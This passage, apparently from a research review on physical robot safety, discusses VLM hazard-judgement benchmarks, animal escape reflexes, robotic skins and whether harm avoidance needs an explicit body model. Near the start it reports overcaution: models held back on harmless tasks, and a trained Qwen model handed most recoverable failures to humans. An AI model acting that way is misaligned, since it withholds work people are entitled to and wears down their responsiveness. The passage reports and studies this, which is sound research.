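| Qwen3.5-4B after training | Image | 79% | 68% | 52% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | Sequence | 53% | 42% | 27% | 72% |

Claude and GPT-6 Astra almost never agreed to a harmful request. Most of their errors were in choosing the wrong response, often by holding back when the task was harmless. When they chose correctly, they usually identified the risk too. They had more trouble with precautions. In sequences that called for them, even after getting the response and the risk right, GPT-6 Astra failed to propose a workable action 27% of the time and Claude 20%. The test was fairly lenient, since an answer had to include only half of the expected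 precautions.

Unclear reference answers explain little of this. Three additional experts relabelled a sample without seeing the reference answers, and the response most of them chose matched the reference answer more than 90% of the time. But the images came from a video generator, so they may lack details that matter in a real kitchen.

Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples. After training, the larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the right response to single images more often than Claude did, but the actions it proposed were still worse than Claude's. It also became too ready to ask for help, and the share of recoverable failures it handed to a human rose from 7% to 56%. Asking for help this often is safe, but people may soon stop responding.

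### Geometry, body or judgement

The evidence suggests that vision-language models misjudge imminent contact mainly because they lack accurate geometric information. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking near a wheeled robot, using motion capture to measure the true distances. Asked whether the robot was within 1 metre, the model was right in 52% of 50 clips, about the same as guessing. Its answer followed from its own distance estimates in 49 clips, so almost all the errors came from those estimates, which had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances.

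GPT-5.5 did better at predicting an approach, with 66% correct. The images in that task were half a second apart instead of a tenth, which made it easier to see the robot growing in the image, the cue behind tau. These results are only a check on the simulated ones, because there were so few clips and the cameras were on people's heads rather than on the robot.

It is harder to tell how much missing knowledge of the body contributes. In tests on real arms, GPT-4o did better with the reach image, which suggests that it lacked information about the arm. In TouchSafeBench, the models received the robot's length and width in words but no joint readings, and Wang and colleagues could not separate the effect of body shape from that of the camera's position. VLMs also struggled to pick out the robot's own body in the earlier test. But models still broke limits that were stated outright in ASIMOV-2.0,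 so supplying facts about the body isn't enough if the model doesn't connect them to the objects it sees.

Vision-language models have less trouble judging consequences in text than in action. The models could usually name the likely injury, but were less reliable at predicting what an action would change or choosing precautions. Lu and colleagues found that the main difficulty in household tasks was noticing the risk.

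No study changed all three factors in the same scenes. Researchers could test this directly by taking clips in which a model missed a collision and adding the true distances to some, the robot's outline to others, and both to the rest. Errors that remained when the model had both would be more likely to come from judgement.

VLMs can also be too slow to prevent collisions. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, each answer took three to ten seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 5 metres in three seconds. A VLM that slow can decide in advance that a child shouldn't be handed a knife, but faster software has to keep the robot's elbow away from the child.

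## How learned controllers differ from animals in perceiving danger

A mouse can start running from an object overhead within a quarter of a second, even if it has never encountered one before. A vision-language model may need several seconds to answer a question about a camera image, and a policy that moves a robot may have no response to approaching objects. Animals also learn from pain, feel contact anywhere on the body and can stop one action to start another. But animals misjudge danger too, and engineers can remove some of these differences, so learned controllers are not necessarily more dangerous than animals.

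### Escape without learning

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put ten mice, one at a time, in a box with a screen for a ceiling. A black disc appeared above the mouse on a grey background and grew from 2 to 20 degrees across in 250 milliseconds, as a diving hawk might appear to. Most of the mice ran to a shelter and the others froze. Three began to run before the disc had finished growing.

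Mice did not flee within a second from a white disc, a shrinking disc, a disc that darkened without growing, or a black disc that grew ten times more slowly than the one that triggers rapid escape. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from an overhead disc in 75% of trials, typically after 0.45 seconds, but from a disc at their side in only 53%, typically after 1.79 seconds. A pale robot arm that approached slowly from the side would probably not trigger rapid escape.

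Fruit flies have a pair of unusually thick nerve cells, the giant fibres, which carry a signal from the brain towards the leg and wing muscles in 0.29 milliseconds. The fibres fire when an approaching object spans about 40 degrees of the fly's view, and trigger a take-off that lasts less than 7 milliseconds. In *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation* (2025), Chai, Morrow and colleagues silenced these cells and filmed attacks by damselflies. The altered flies escaped about half as often as normal ones, though the comparison includes only 31 attacks.

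A trigger based on visual angle gives a different amount of warning for each object. If an object of half-width r approaches at speed v, the time left when it spans an angle θ is

t = (r / v) / tan(θ / 2)

At 40 degrees, this is about 2.7 times r / v. Chai and colleagues' fast test stimulus had an r / v of 10 milliseconds, which leaves the fly about 27 milliseconds. On a robot rolling at 2 metres per second towards a person half a metre wide, the same trigger would fire 0.34 seconds before contact, just short of the 0.35 seconds that the robot in the earlier braking example needed to stop. For a hand 10 centimetres wide, it would fire only 0.07 seconds before contact. The 40-degree threshold works for a fly, which can leave the ground in a few milliseconds, but a robot that takes longer to stop needs a different one.

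Locusts have a similar detector, which Santer, Rind and Simmons (2012), in *Predator versus Prey*, tested with simulated bird attacks. When the neuron fires fast enough, a flying locust stops beating its wings, raises them and glides. *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* describes the firing rate as

f = θ′ exp(−αθ)

where θ′ is the speed at which the visual angle grows and α is a constant. The first factor rises as the object approaches, while the second falls. For an object moving at constant speed, the rate peaks when the time left is α r / v, so the peak always comes at the same visual angle.

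A newly created policy has no such response, because its weights are random or come from a VLM that learned to describe pictures rather than avoid collisions. But it can acquire one through training. The simulated humanoids with proximity sensors learned to dodge balls in about 20 minutes of computing. Engineers can also build in a detector, as the memristor paper does in hardware. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* reports that other researchers had used a model of the locust neuron to keep roving robots from colliding. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* applies models of two such neurons to robot traffic.

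### Falls and pain

Infants learning to walk fall about 17 times an hour, according to *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024). They usually resume playing within two seconds. An infant is short, light and slow, so a fall involves about an eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and speed.

Ossmy and colleagues tested whether errors with such minor consequences help learning. They trained a simulated robot, 57 centimetres tall, to follow paths that 75 infants had taken during play, and varied the penalty for falling from zero to 100 times the usual value. Over 12,500 simulations, robots with no penalty walked farthest and best, and those with the largest penalty did worst. The benefit of a low penalty was greater on unfamiliar paths. However, even with no penalty, a fall took up time and so reduced the robot's reward. The study also considered only falls that hurt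 nobody, and a penalty that makes a robot walk less well may be justified if it keeps the robot from falling on a child.

Robots can gain experience of falling in simulation, where they can fall thousands of times without damage, but they lack experience of hitting people. Demonstrations are a poor source of this experience because demonstrators try not to hit anything, and the LIBERO-Safety training set contained no collisions. A policy that imitates such demonstrations has examples of avoiding contact, but none of backing away after it.

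Animals respond to harmful contact through nociception, the detection of stimuli that could damage the body. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) distinguishes nociception from pain as a feeling, and attributes only nociception to robots. Its robot arm has a pressure-sensitive skin, and a formula converts the pressure into a "pain gain" that determines how the arm withdraws. If the pressure rises or someone touches another spot during the withdrawal, the arm adjusts its movement. It then returns to where it was and resumes its task.

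Another skin, which Gao Yuyu, Yu Xinge and colleagues published in December 2025, detects excessive pressure and damage to itself, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025). *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin* reports that it can resolve a force of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of one gram. According to TechSpot, pressure above a threshold triggers a movement without involving the central controller, and an arm fitted with the skin recoiled in tests. Each sensor also sends a regular pulse to confirm that it works, so a missing pulse indicates a cut or a loose connection.

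*Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (Łysoń, November 2026) reports on a robotic hand from China that pulled back from a needle but could also grip a pencil lead half a millimetre thick. This combination is useful because a robot that recoiled from every contact could not work. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a reflex triggered by heat, in which an arm makes a preset movement once a sensor's voltage passes a threshold.

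These reflexes can protect people as well as robots, because a robot and a person in contact press on each other with equal force. But a threshold that suits the robot's skin may be too high for a person's face, and an arm that jerks back from one person can hit another. A reflex alone also does not make the robot avoid the same contact next time, so engineers would have to use the signal that triggers it in training, for instance as a penalty.

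Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that AI models need to monitor internal states comparable to hunger or temperature. They suggest that a machine could behave more safely towards people if its internal states were sensitive to theirs, and cite a finding that artificial agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled. This link matters because pain protects the animal that feels it, and a robot that senses damage to itself could still do nothing to avoid bruising a person.

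### A new posture, a new body

Hoffmann wrote in 2021 that people and animals are very good at adapting to growth, injury and tools, and that robots lag behind. In infants, this ability can be limited at first.

In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap, 76 centimetres deep and up to 90 centimetres wide, and encouraged them to lean across it for a toy. The gap had no safety glass, and an experimenter caught the infants when they fell. Each infant did the task both sitting, a practised posture, and crawling, a newer one. Adolph first found the widest gap the infant could manage on at least two-thirds of attempts, then tested wider ones.

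| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience of the posture | 104 days | 45 days |
| Widest gap they could usually manage | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Share of trials with risky gaps in which they fell | 19% | 61% |

Six infants judged the gaps well when sitting but tried every gap when crawling, including the 90-centimetre one. They also learned little from falling. When an infant fell on the first try at a gap, Adolph immediately presented the same gap again, and infants tried it again on 88% of these trials.

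Adolph concludes that the infants learn the limits of their balance separately for sitting and crawling. A general fear of heights, or a general understanding that bodies need support, should have protected them in both postures. They had practiced crawling less than sitting, which explains much of the difference, but their practice at sitting evidently did not carry over to crawling.

Age does not explain infants' caution at drops either. In *Decisions at the Brink*, six of ten 12-month-olds who had recently started to walk tried to walk over a 90-centimetre drop, while experienced crawlers of the same age rarely tried to crawl over it. Warnings hardly helped, as the new walkers attempted risky drops on 64% of trials when their mothers discouraged them and 55% when their mothers encouraged them. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) adds that experienced walkers found other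 ways down, such as backing or scooting, which suggests that they had learned what they could do and were not simply afraid.

Learned controllers can also make worse judgments when the body changes. PhysVLM was less accurate at judging reach for arms it had not trained on, although those arms were also real rather than simulated, which may have contributed to the errors. A policy trained with a short gripper may likewise misjudge its clearance with a long one, as an infant who has just started walking misjudges a drop.

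*Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) describes infants who, with experience, adapt to new conditions within a posture. After some weeks of practice, their judgement is good again. A policy whose weights stay fixed after delivery never recovers its judgement by itself. However, unlike the parents of a baby who is first standing up, an engineer can train the policy on many simulated grippers beforehand and keep a robot with a new gripper away from people until it has passed a test.

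### Touch, sight and blind spots

*Bioinspired spiking architecture enables energy constrained touch encoding* notes that human touch covers the whole body, whereas robots that work near people often rely on a few force, torque or proximity sensors. Many VLAs receive only joint readings and images from a few cameras. If a worker's hand is between the robot's elbow and a shelf, out of view of the cameras, the input may contain no sign of the hand until the elbow presses on it.

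Joint sensors can detect some contacts without a skin, because a push on the arm changes the torque at the joints. But torque is force times distance from the joint, so a push of 20 newtons on the upper arm, 30 centimetres from the shoulder, adds 6 newton-metres at the shoulder, the same as a push of 60 newtons at 10 centimetres. From that reading alone, the software can't distinguish a gentle contact from one three times as hard or locate the person the arm is touching, whereas a skin can sense both the force of a contact and its location.

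The Russian technology site iXBT.com reported in August 2026 that the companies Hanwei Technology and Zhuoyide had presented what the site called the world's first electronic skin for a robot's entire body. Unlike the proximity sensors described earlier, the skin detects a person only on contact. It also doesn't help a robot whose VLA has never trained with touch, unless engineers retrain the VLA or connect the skin to a separate reflex.

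Animals and robots each have advantages in vision. *Responses of a locust visual interneuron* notes that insects can detect motion over a wide range of angles, which a robot with one forward-facing camera can't do. But a robot can have cameras on every side, a ceiling-mounted camera, and lidar that works in the dark. A mouse can't add sensors, and its fast escape response works best for threats from above.

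### Reacting in the middle of an action

A fly can escape using its giant fibres or other nerve cells that trigger a slower, steadier take-off. Chai and colleagues found that silencing the giant fibres made the take-off itself longer but did not delay the start of the escape. In their account, both routes can be active at once, and when a threat is close, the giant fibres' signal arrives first and forces the quick take-off. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes the traditional view that such escapes trade flexibility for speed, and so vary little in timing or direction.

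A VLA that finishes each action chunk before using a new image has no equivalent. Engineers can add a second, faster route, such as the safety filters described earlier. The times below measure different things but give an idea of the scale.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Signal along a fly's giant fibre | 0.29 ms |
| A fly's quick take-off, once it has begun | under 7 ms |
| VLPSA's update of its obstacle map | 8.5 ms |
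| One complete cycle of the KNOWS filter | 49 ms |
| Fastest mice starting to flee an overhead disc | under 250 ms |
| Wait for a half-second action chunk to finish | up to 500 ms |

A robot with a fast filter can therefore begin to respond sooner than a mouse, but slowing a heavy arm then takes extra time, as running does for the mouse. Animals also can't always react immediately. Santer and colleagues explain that the locust's neuron seems to trigger a glide only if its signal arrives while the wings are rising, so the response is delayed if the signal arrives at another point in the wingbeat.

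### From difference to danger

These differences do not establish that a learned controller is more dangerous than an animal, partly because animals often fail to avoid danger. Santer and colleagues estimated from film that black kites attack at about 10.8 metres per second and catch their locust in roughly 80% of attempts. In the laboratory, when a simulated predator approached at the fastest speed expected of a kite, fewer than 30% of the locusts' glides began before impact. People also do badly at first. At the trauma centre studied in *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years*, falls caused 77.9% of the injuries to children under two, although some of these happened because an adult dropped the child.

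Animals' responses to danger also evolved to protect the animal itself. A fly that jumps away from a damselfly does not need to consider what it might land on. A robot near people has to detect the dangers it creates for others, and even a perfect copy of a fly's escape circuit would be of limited use for this.

The harm from a fall depends on the body as well as on perception. Infants fall often, but their falls are mostly harmless because they are small, not because they perceive danger well. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, the 4.5-kilogram robot in the walking simulations releases about 13 joules when it falls over, while a 70-kilogram humanoid 1.75 metres tall releases about 600. The humanoid is therefore far more dangerous, even if both robots perceive danger equally well.

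Machines can also share what they learn, unlike infants at the edge of a gap. Suppose a particular near miss occurs once in 2,000 hours of work. A single robot working full time encounters it about once a year, but a fleet of 150 encounters it about every 13 working hours, and engineers can send a correction to every robot. However, a flaw in the shared software is also present in every robot, whereas one infant's recklessness does not spread to others.

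The collision rates in the earlier tests are more direct evidence of danger than a comparison with animals. The comparison is more useful for finding out what to fix:

| What the controller lacks | What engineers can add | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| An escape response from the start | A looming detector, or training in avoidance before delivery | Choosing a trigger that suits the robot's speed and brakes |
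| Experience of causing harm | Simulated collisions, or penalties based on signals from a skin | Simulating people and their injuries accurately |
| Adjustment to a changed body | Training on many bodies, and tests after each change | Detecting a change that nobody reported |
| Touch over the whole body | A skin or proximity sensors | Covering tools and carried objects |
| Reactions during an action | Shorter chunks, or a filter or reflex that can interrupt them | Finding a movement that is safe for everyone nearby |

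The differences in sensing and timing are mostly matters of design and cost, since the skins, cameras and fast filters already exist. The missing escape response is also mostly a matter of design and cost. Experience of harm is harder to supply because robots can't be allowed to learn by injuring people. Adjusting to a changed body is partly a design problem. A technician who fits a longer gripper can start a new round of training, but a robot that bends a finger during a shift has to detect the change itself, preferably before the finger touches anyone.

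## Does avoiding harm require an explicit self-model?

A robot with a bent finger is more likely to hurt someone if its software still assumes a straight one. Designers disagree about whether avoiding such harm takes a separate model of the body. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Whether a motion causes harm depends on the shape, dynamics and current state of the robot's body.
2. A robot that avoids harm reliably in many situations must therefore use information about its body.
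3. Using that information across enough situations amounts to having a model of the body.
4. The model must be explicit, not just implicit in the controller.

### From harm to information about the body

The harm a robot can do clearly depends on its body. Under the contact model in ISO/TS 15066, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms that hits someone's chest at 0.8 metres per second produces a peak force of about 270 newtons, just under the 280-newton limit. If the arm picks up a load that raises its effective mass to 15 kilograms, the same motion produces about 420 newtons against a person in the same position.

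Someone therefore has to use information about the robot's body, but it doesn't have to be the robot. An engineer who places a fence beyond an arm's furthest reach has used the arm's length, so the arm's software can ignore that length. A robot that is too light, soft and slow to hurt anyone doesn't need the information either. These solutions fail when a robot has to do heavy work near people while its loads and tools change, because a safety margin wide enough for the worst case would keep the robot too far away to do the work.

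Even then, the robot may need very little information. The robot in the braking example needed 0.35 seconds of warning. That requirement is a fact about its body, but few people would call a single threshold a model.

### The good regulator theorem

Supporters of the third premise can appeal to a well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose actions R combine with the events S in the rest of the system to produce an outcome Z. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

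H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose a person stands to the left or right of an arm equally often, and the arm swings either way at random. It hits the person half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. If it always swings away from the person, the entropy is zero.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible has one fixed response to each event in the system, so R = h(S), where h is a mapping from events to responses. If the regulator gave two responses to the same event and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome was already more common. If both responses led to the same outcome, it could be made simpler by dropping one. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's events to the regulator's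 responses.

The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. An arm that always swings towards the person also has an entropy of zero. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same point about a regulator that reliably keeps the streets full of garbage. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby defined success as low entropy and never claimed that this made the outcome desirable. That reply is fair, but it means the theorem is not about avoiding harm.

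The mapping can also be trivial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof allows the regulator to observe the system's state directly, so a regulator that copies its input to its output counts as a model. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also counts. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call them "unnecessarily complex".

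Wentworth then worked out conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to remember what it needs from the earlier stage.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
- The later information can set many different tasks, so that any relevant difference in what it learned earlier changes the best decision in at least one of them.

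The memory must then contain the probability of each possible state of the system, given the earlier information, and nothing else. Similarly, a robot that picks up a long box can sense the box's length and weight while lifting it, but may find out only later whether it has to turn in a corridor, pass a colleague or put the box on a shelf. If its only task were to carry boxes down a straight corridor, it could store only a safe speed.

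In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every successful regulator, including one that can't fully observe its surroundings, by weakening what "model" means. For each internal state of the agent, an observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur with it while regulation succeeds, and treats that list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues showed that these beliefs change consistently with what the agent does and senses. Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The third premise is true on this definition, but the definition is so broad that even a fence has a model of the robot behind it.

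### Extracting a model from a policy

A more demanding result comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves. By a world model they mean the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof makes these assumptions:

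- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and does not choose between them at random.
- For every goal made of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose the command "extend the arm" makes the elbow touch a shelf 30% of the time. The agent must extend the arm ten times, each time from the same starting state, and bet on whether the elbow will touch the shelf at most r times or more than r times. It succeeds if its bet is correct. Its first action commits it to one of the two bets, so an observer can see which it chose.

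The chance of at most two touches is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more" when r is 2 and on "at most" when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability of a touch is between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

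√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With n = 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error is about 0.06 for an event with a probability of 0.2. For an event that happens once in a thousand actions, the bound is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so the extracted model could leave the event out. Reducing the bound to half the true probability would take goals of almost 9,000 steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. This is a serious gap for safety because the worst collisions are usually rare.

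Another problem is that the theorem assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. That holds when a robot's elbow brushes a shelf, but not when it causes a permanent injury. The theorem may still apply to the part of a robot's work where every mistake is reversible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates, but the extracted model still had a low average error. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

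They also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate results needs no such model. It can choose between swerving left and right if it has learned only that left works more often. Its policy then contains no usable information about how often either works.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result now covers agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, as long as the failure rate is below one half. An agent that decides each bet by tossing a coin can achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing.

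Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't act at random. In the shelf example, an observer can ask a perfect agent to choose between touching the shelf on the next attempt and staying clear of it for several attempts in a row. The agent prefers staying clear three times (a 34% chance) to touching the shelf once (30%), but prefers touching it once to staying clear four times (24%). From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of touching the shelf on a single attempt is between 0.28 and 0.32.

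Cifuentes points out that in the extension to partial observation, the goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to detect that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without a model of what it can't observe. A robot whose rewards depend only on what its cameras show could therefore perform perfectly without any information about an elbow that the cameras never capture.

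### Is the body in the model?

These theorems are about an agent's environment, which may or may not include its body. Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. They place the regulator in the hunter's brain and count the hunter's posture among the disturbances, so the body is part of what the brain has to deal with. Virgo and colleagues regard the boundary between agent and environment as the observer's choice.

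In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of what happens next. The state therefore has to include the robot's posture whenever posture affects the result, and the extracted model has to predict how commands change that posture. The state doesn't have to include the forearm's length, because that length never changes and its effects are already part of the probabilities.

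A model that predicts contact may not separate the robot's body from its surroundings. The same command can cause the same contact whether a shelf is 10 centimetres closer or the forearm is 10 centimetres longer. A model of one arm and one shelf can therefore predict the contact without representing the distance to the shelf or the length of the forearm. Separating the two matters once the robot moves to another shelf or gets a new gripper.

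A robot that changes its own tools could include the current tool in the state, much like the body variable Zhu suggests. The theorem would then require its policy to contain information about how each tool affects the results. The theorem would not cover a permanently bent finger, because the robot can't return to its earlier state.

Richens and colleagues also compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. They conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to achieve new goals in the same environment. If a changed body counts as a new environment, a policy that succeeds at many tasks with one gripper may not contain enough information to work with another.

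The third premise therefore holds for a robot that can pursue many long-term goals, in the sense that its policy must contain information about how its body responds to commands. A robot that only has to dodge obstacles may need much less of this information.

### Brooks's objection and three replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. According to Richens and colleagues, he held that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of the world. Relying on current sensor readings has a safety advantage, because a stored description may be out of date.

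The theorem by Richens and colleagues contradicts Brooks only if "no representation" means that the policy contains no model in any form. The theorem doesn't require a separate part that stores the model, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan. Digit's learned controllers, whose information about the body is implicit, are consistent with both views.

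One reply to Brooks is that safety guarantees, such as those of barrier filters, require an explicit description of geometry. Another is that when a robot's body changes, an explicit model is easier to correct than a neural network. People also need to inspect the model so they can catch errors before an accident happens.

Engineers can't rely on extraction to inspect a real arm's policy without an explicit model, because it would take too many queries. A seven-joint arm needs 10²⁸ grid cells, and querying the policy once for each cell would take about 300 trillion years at a million queries per second. Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better. Even if engineers had a complete copy, they could only use it to read what the policy contains, because correcting an error in the copy would not change the policy.

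### Four test cases

Reflexive dodging supports Brooks's view, since the simulated humanoids avoided balls without a separate body model. The simulator they trained in did contain a model of their bodies, but training in simulation was chosen for cost and safety. In principle, a sturdy robot could learn the same response from real balls.

A newly grasped object is a harder case for Brooks. VLPSA collided much less often when its software added the held object to the robot's explicit model. Brooks could answer that the robot should keep looking at the object, but the robot can't see the object's far end once it goes behind a shelf. The robot then has to remember the object's size, as in Wentworth's two-stage problem. But Wentworth's proof holds for any encoding of that memory, so it could be a pattern of network activity that nobody can read. The VLPSA tests did not include a controller trained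 to remember objects this way, so they show that an explicit model helps, not that it is necessary.

An unreported finger part is a problem whether a robot relies on an explicit self-model or on sensors. The agent that Yang and Xu tested had explicit, easily inspected written facts about its body, but they omitted the finger part. Relying on sensors would have worked no better, since they would have first detected the part on contact.

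Conant and Ashby describe the same weakness in a cow that generates heat when its blood cools. This response can't keep the temperature perfectly constant, because the blood has to cool first. If the cow responds to cold air on its skin, it can act before its blood cools. The equivalent for the gripper is to measure the finger before using it. An explicit model then has the advantage that an engineer has to add the finger only once.

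**With an identical robot in view**, the networks that Chen and colleagues trained almost always picked out the right body before they had a three-dimensional model of it, even though this case seems to call for a self-model more than any other. They needed learned but implicit information about how the robot looks in each posture. The robot needed the explicit model only later, to plan its reaches.

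### Avoidance, adaptation and proof

Implicit information can be enough for ordinary avoidance when the robot's body has not changed since training, so the fourth premise is false in this case. But current controllers have not necessarily learned enough. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in most of its SafeLIBERO runs, and a filter with an explicit model of the arm prevented most of those collisions. An engineer who has to make a robot safer this year has good reason to use such a filter, even though a better-trained controller might not need one.

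To adapt to a changed body, a robot must detect the change and adjust its later behaviour. A robot controlled by a network with memory could do both, for instance by moving a new gripper in front of a camera before anyone comes near. Further training could also work, as practice did for the students with foam bellies, provided it involves no contact with people. The practical advantage of an explicit model is that the robot needs only a correct measurement of the gripper, without any practice.

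Proving that a robot is safe requires explicit facts about its body, because whoever writes the proof has to state what it applies to. These facts can be crude, and they can be stored outside the robot. To place a fence around the two-link arm with its 10-centimetre tool, an engineer needs to know only that no part of it can reach more than 0.80 metres from the shoulder, and can keep that figure in a file. A robot that works among people and picks things up needs a more detailed description, which its software has to update as it works.

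Instead of proving that a robot is safe, engineers can test it, which requires no body model. If a fleet works for a total of N robot-hours without injuring anyone, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N injuries per robot-hour. This holds only if conditions stay the same, so a new gripper would restart the count. After 30,000 robot-hours without an injury, the upper bound is one injury per 10,000 robot-hours, so a fleet of 150 robots working non-stop could still injure someone every 67 hours on average. Showing that the rate is below one injury per million robot-hours would take 3 million robot-hours without an injury, or more than two years of non-stop work by the whole fleet.

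A robot can combine explicit and implicit information. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) proposes a design in which a general-purpose AI model selects the robot's actions, while a low-level controller specific to that robot keeps it stable and enforces its control limits. A separate monitor can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the AI model. Some plans, such as looking in the drawer before the cabinet, could then transfer to a different robot, while body-specific information stays in the low-level controller. The proposal does not test whether this design makes people safer.

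### A body model without a concept of oneself

A robot doesn't need a concept of itself to dodge obstacles, adapt or be proven safe. To dodge, its controller has to link sensor readings to movements. To adapt, it has to compare what it predicted with what happened. A safety proof requires lengths, speeds and braking rates. An engineer could label the geometry "arm 7" instead of "my arm" and every calculation would give the same result.

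The model could even run on a computer on the wall. People would be equally safe if that computer received the same sensor readings and could stop the robot just as quickly, although it would be modelling a body that isn't its own. The software must identify which body its commands will move, but a cable connection or matching joint readings can establish this.
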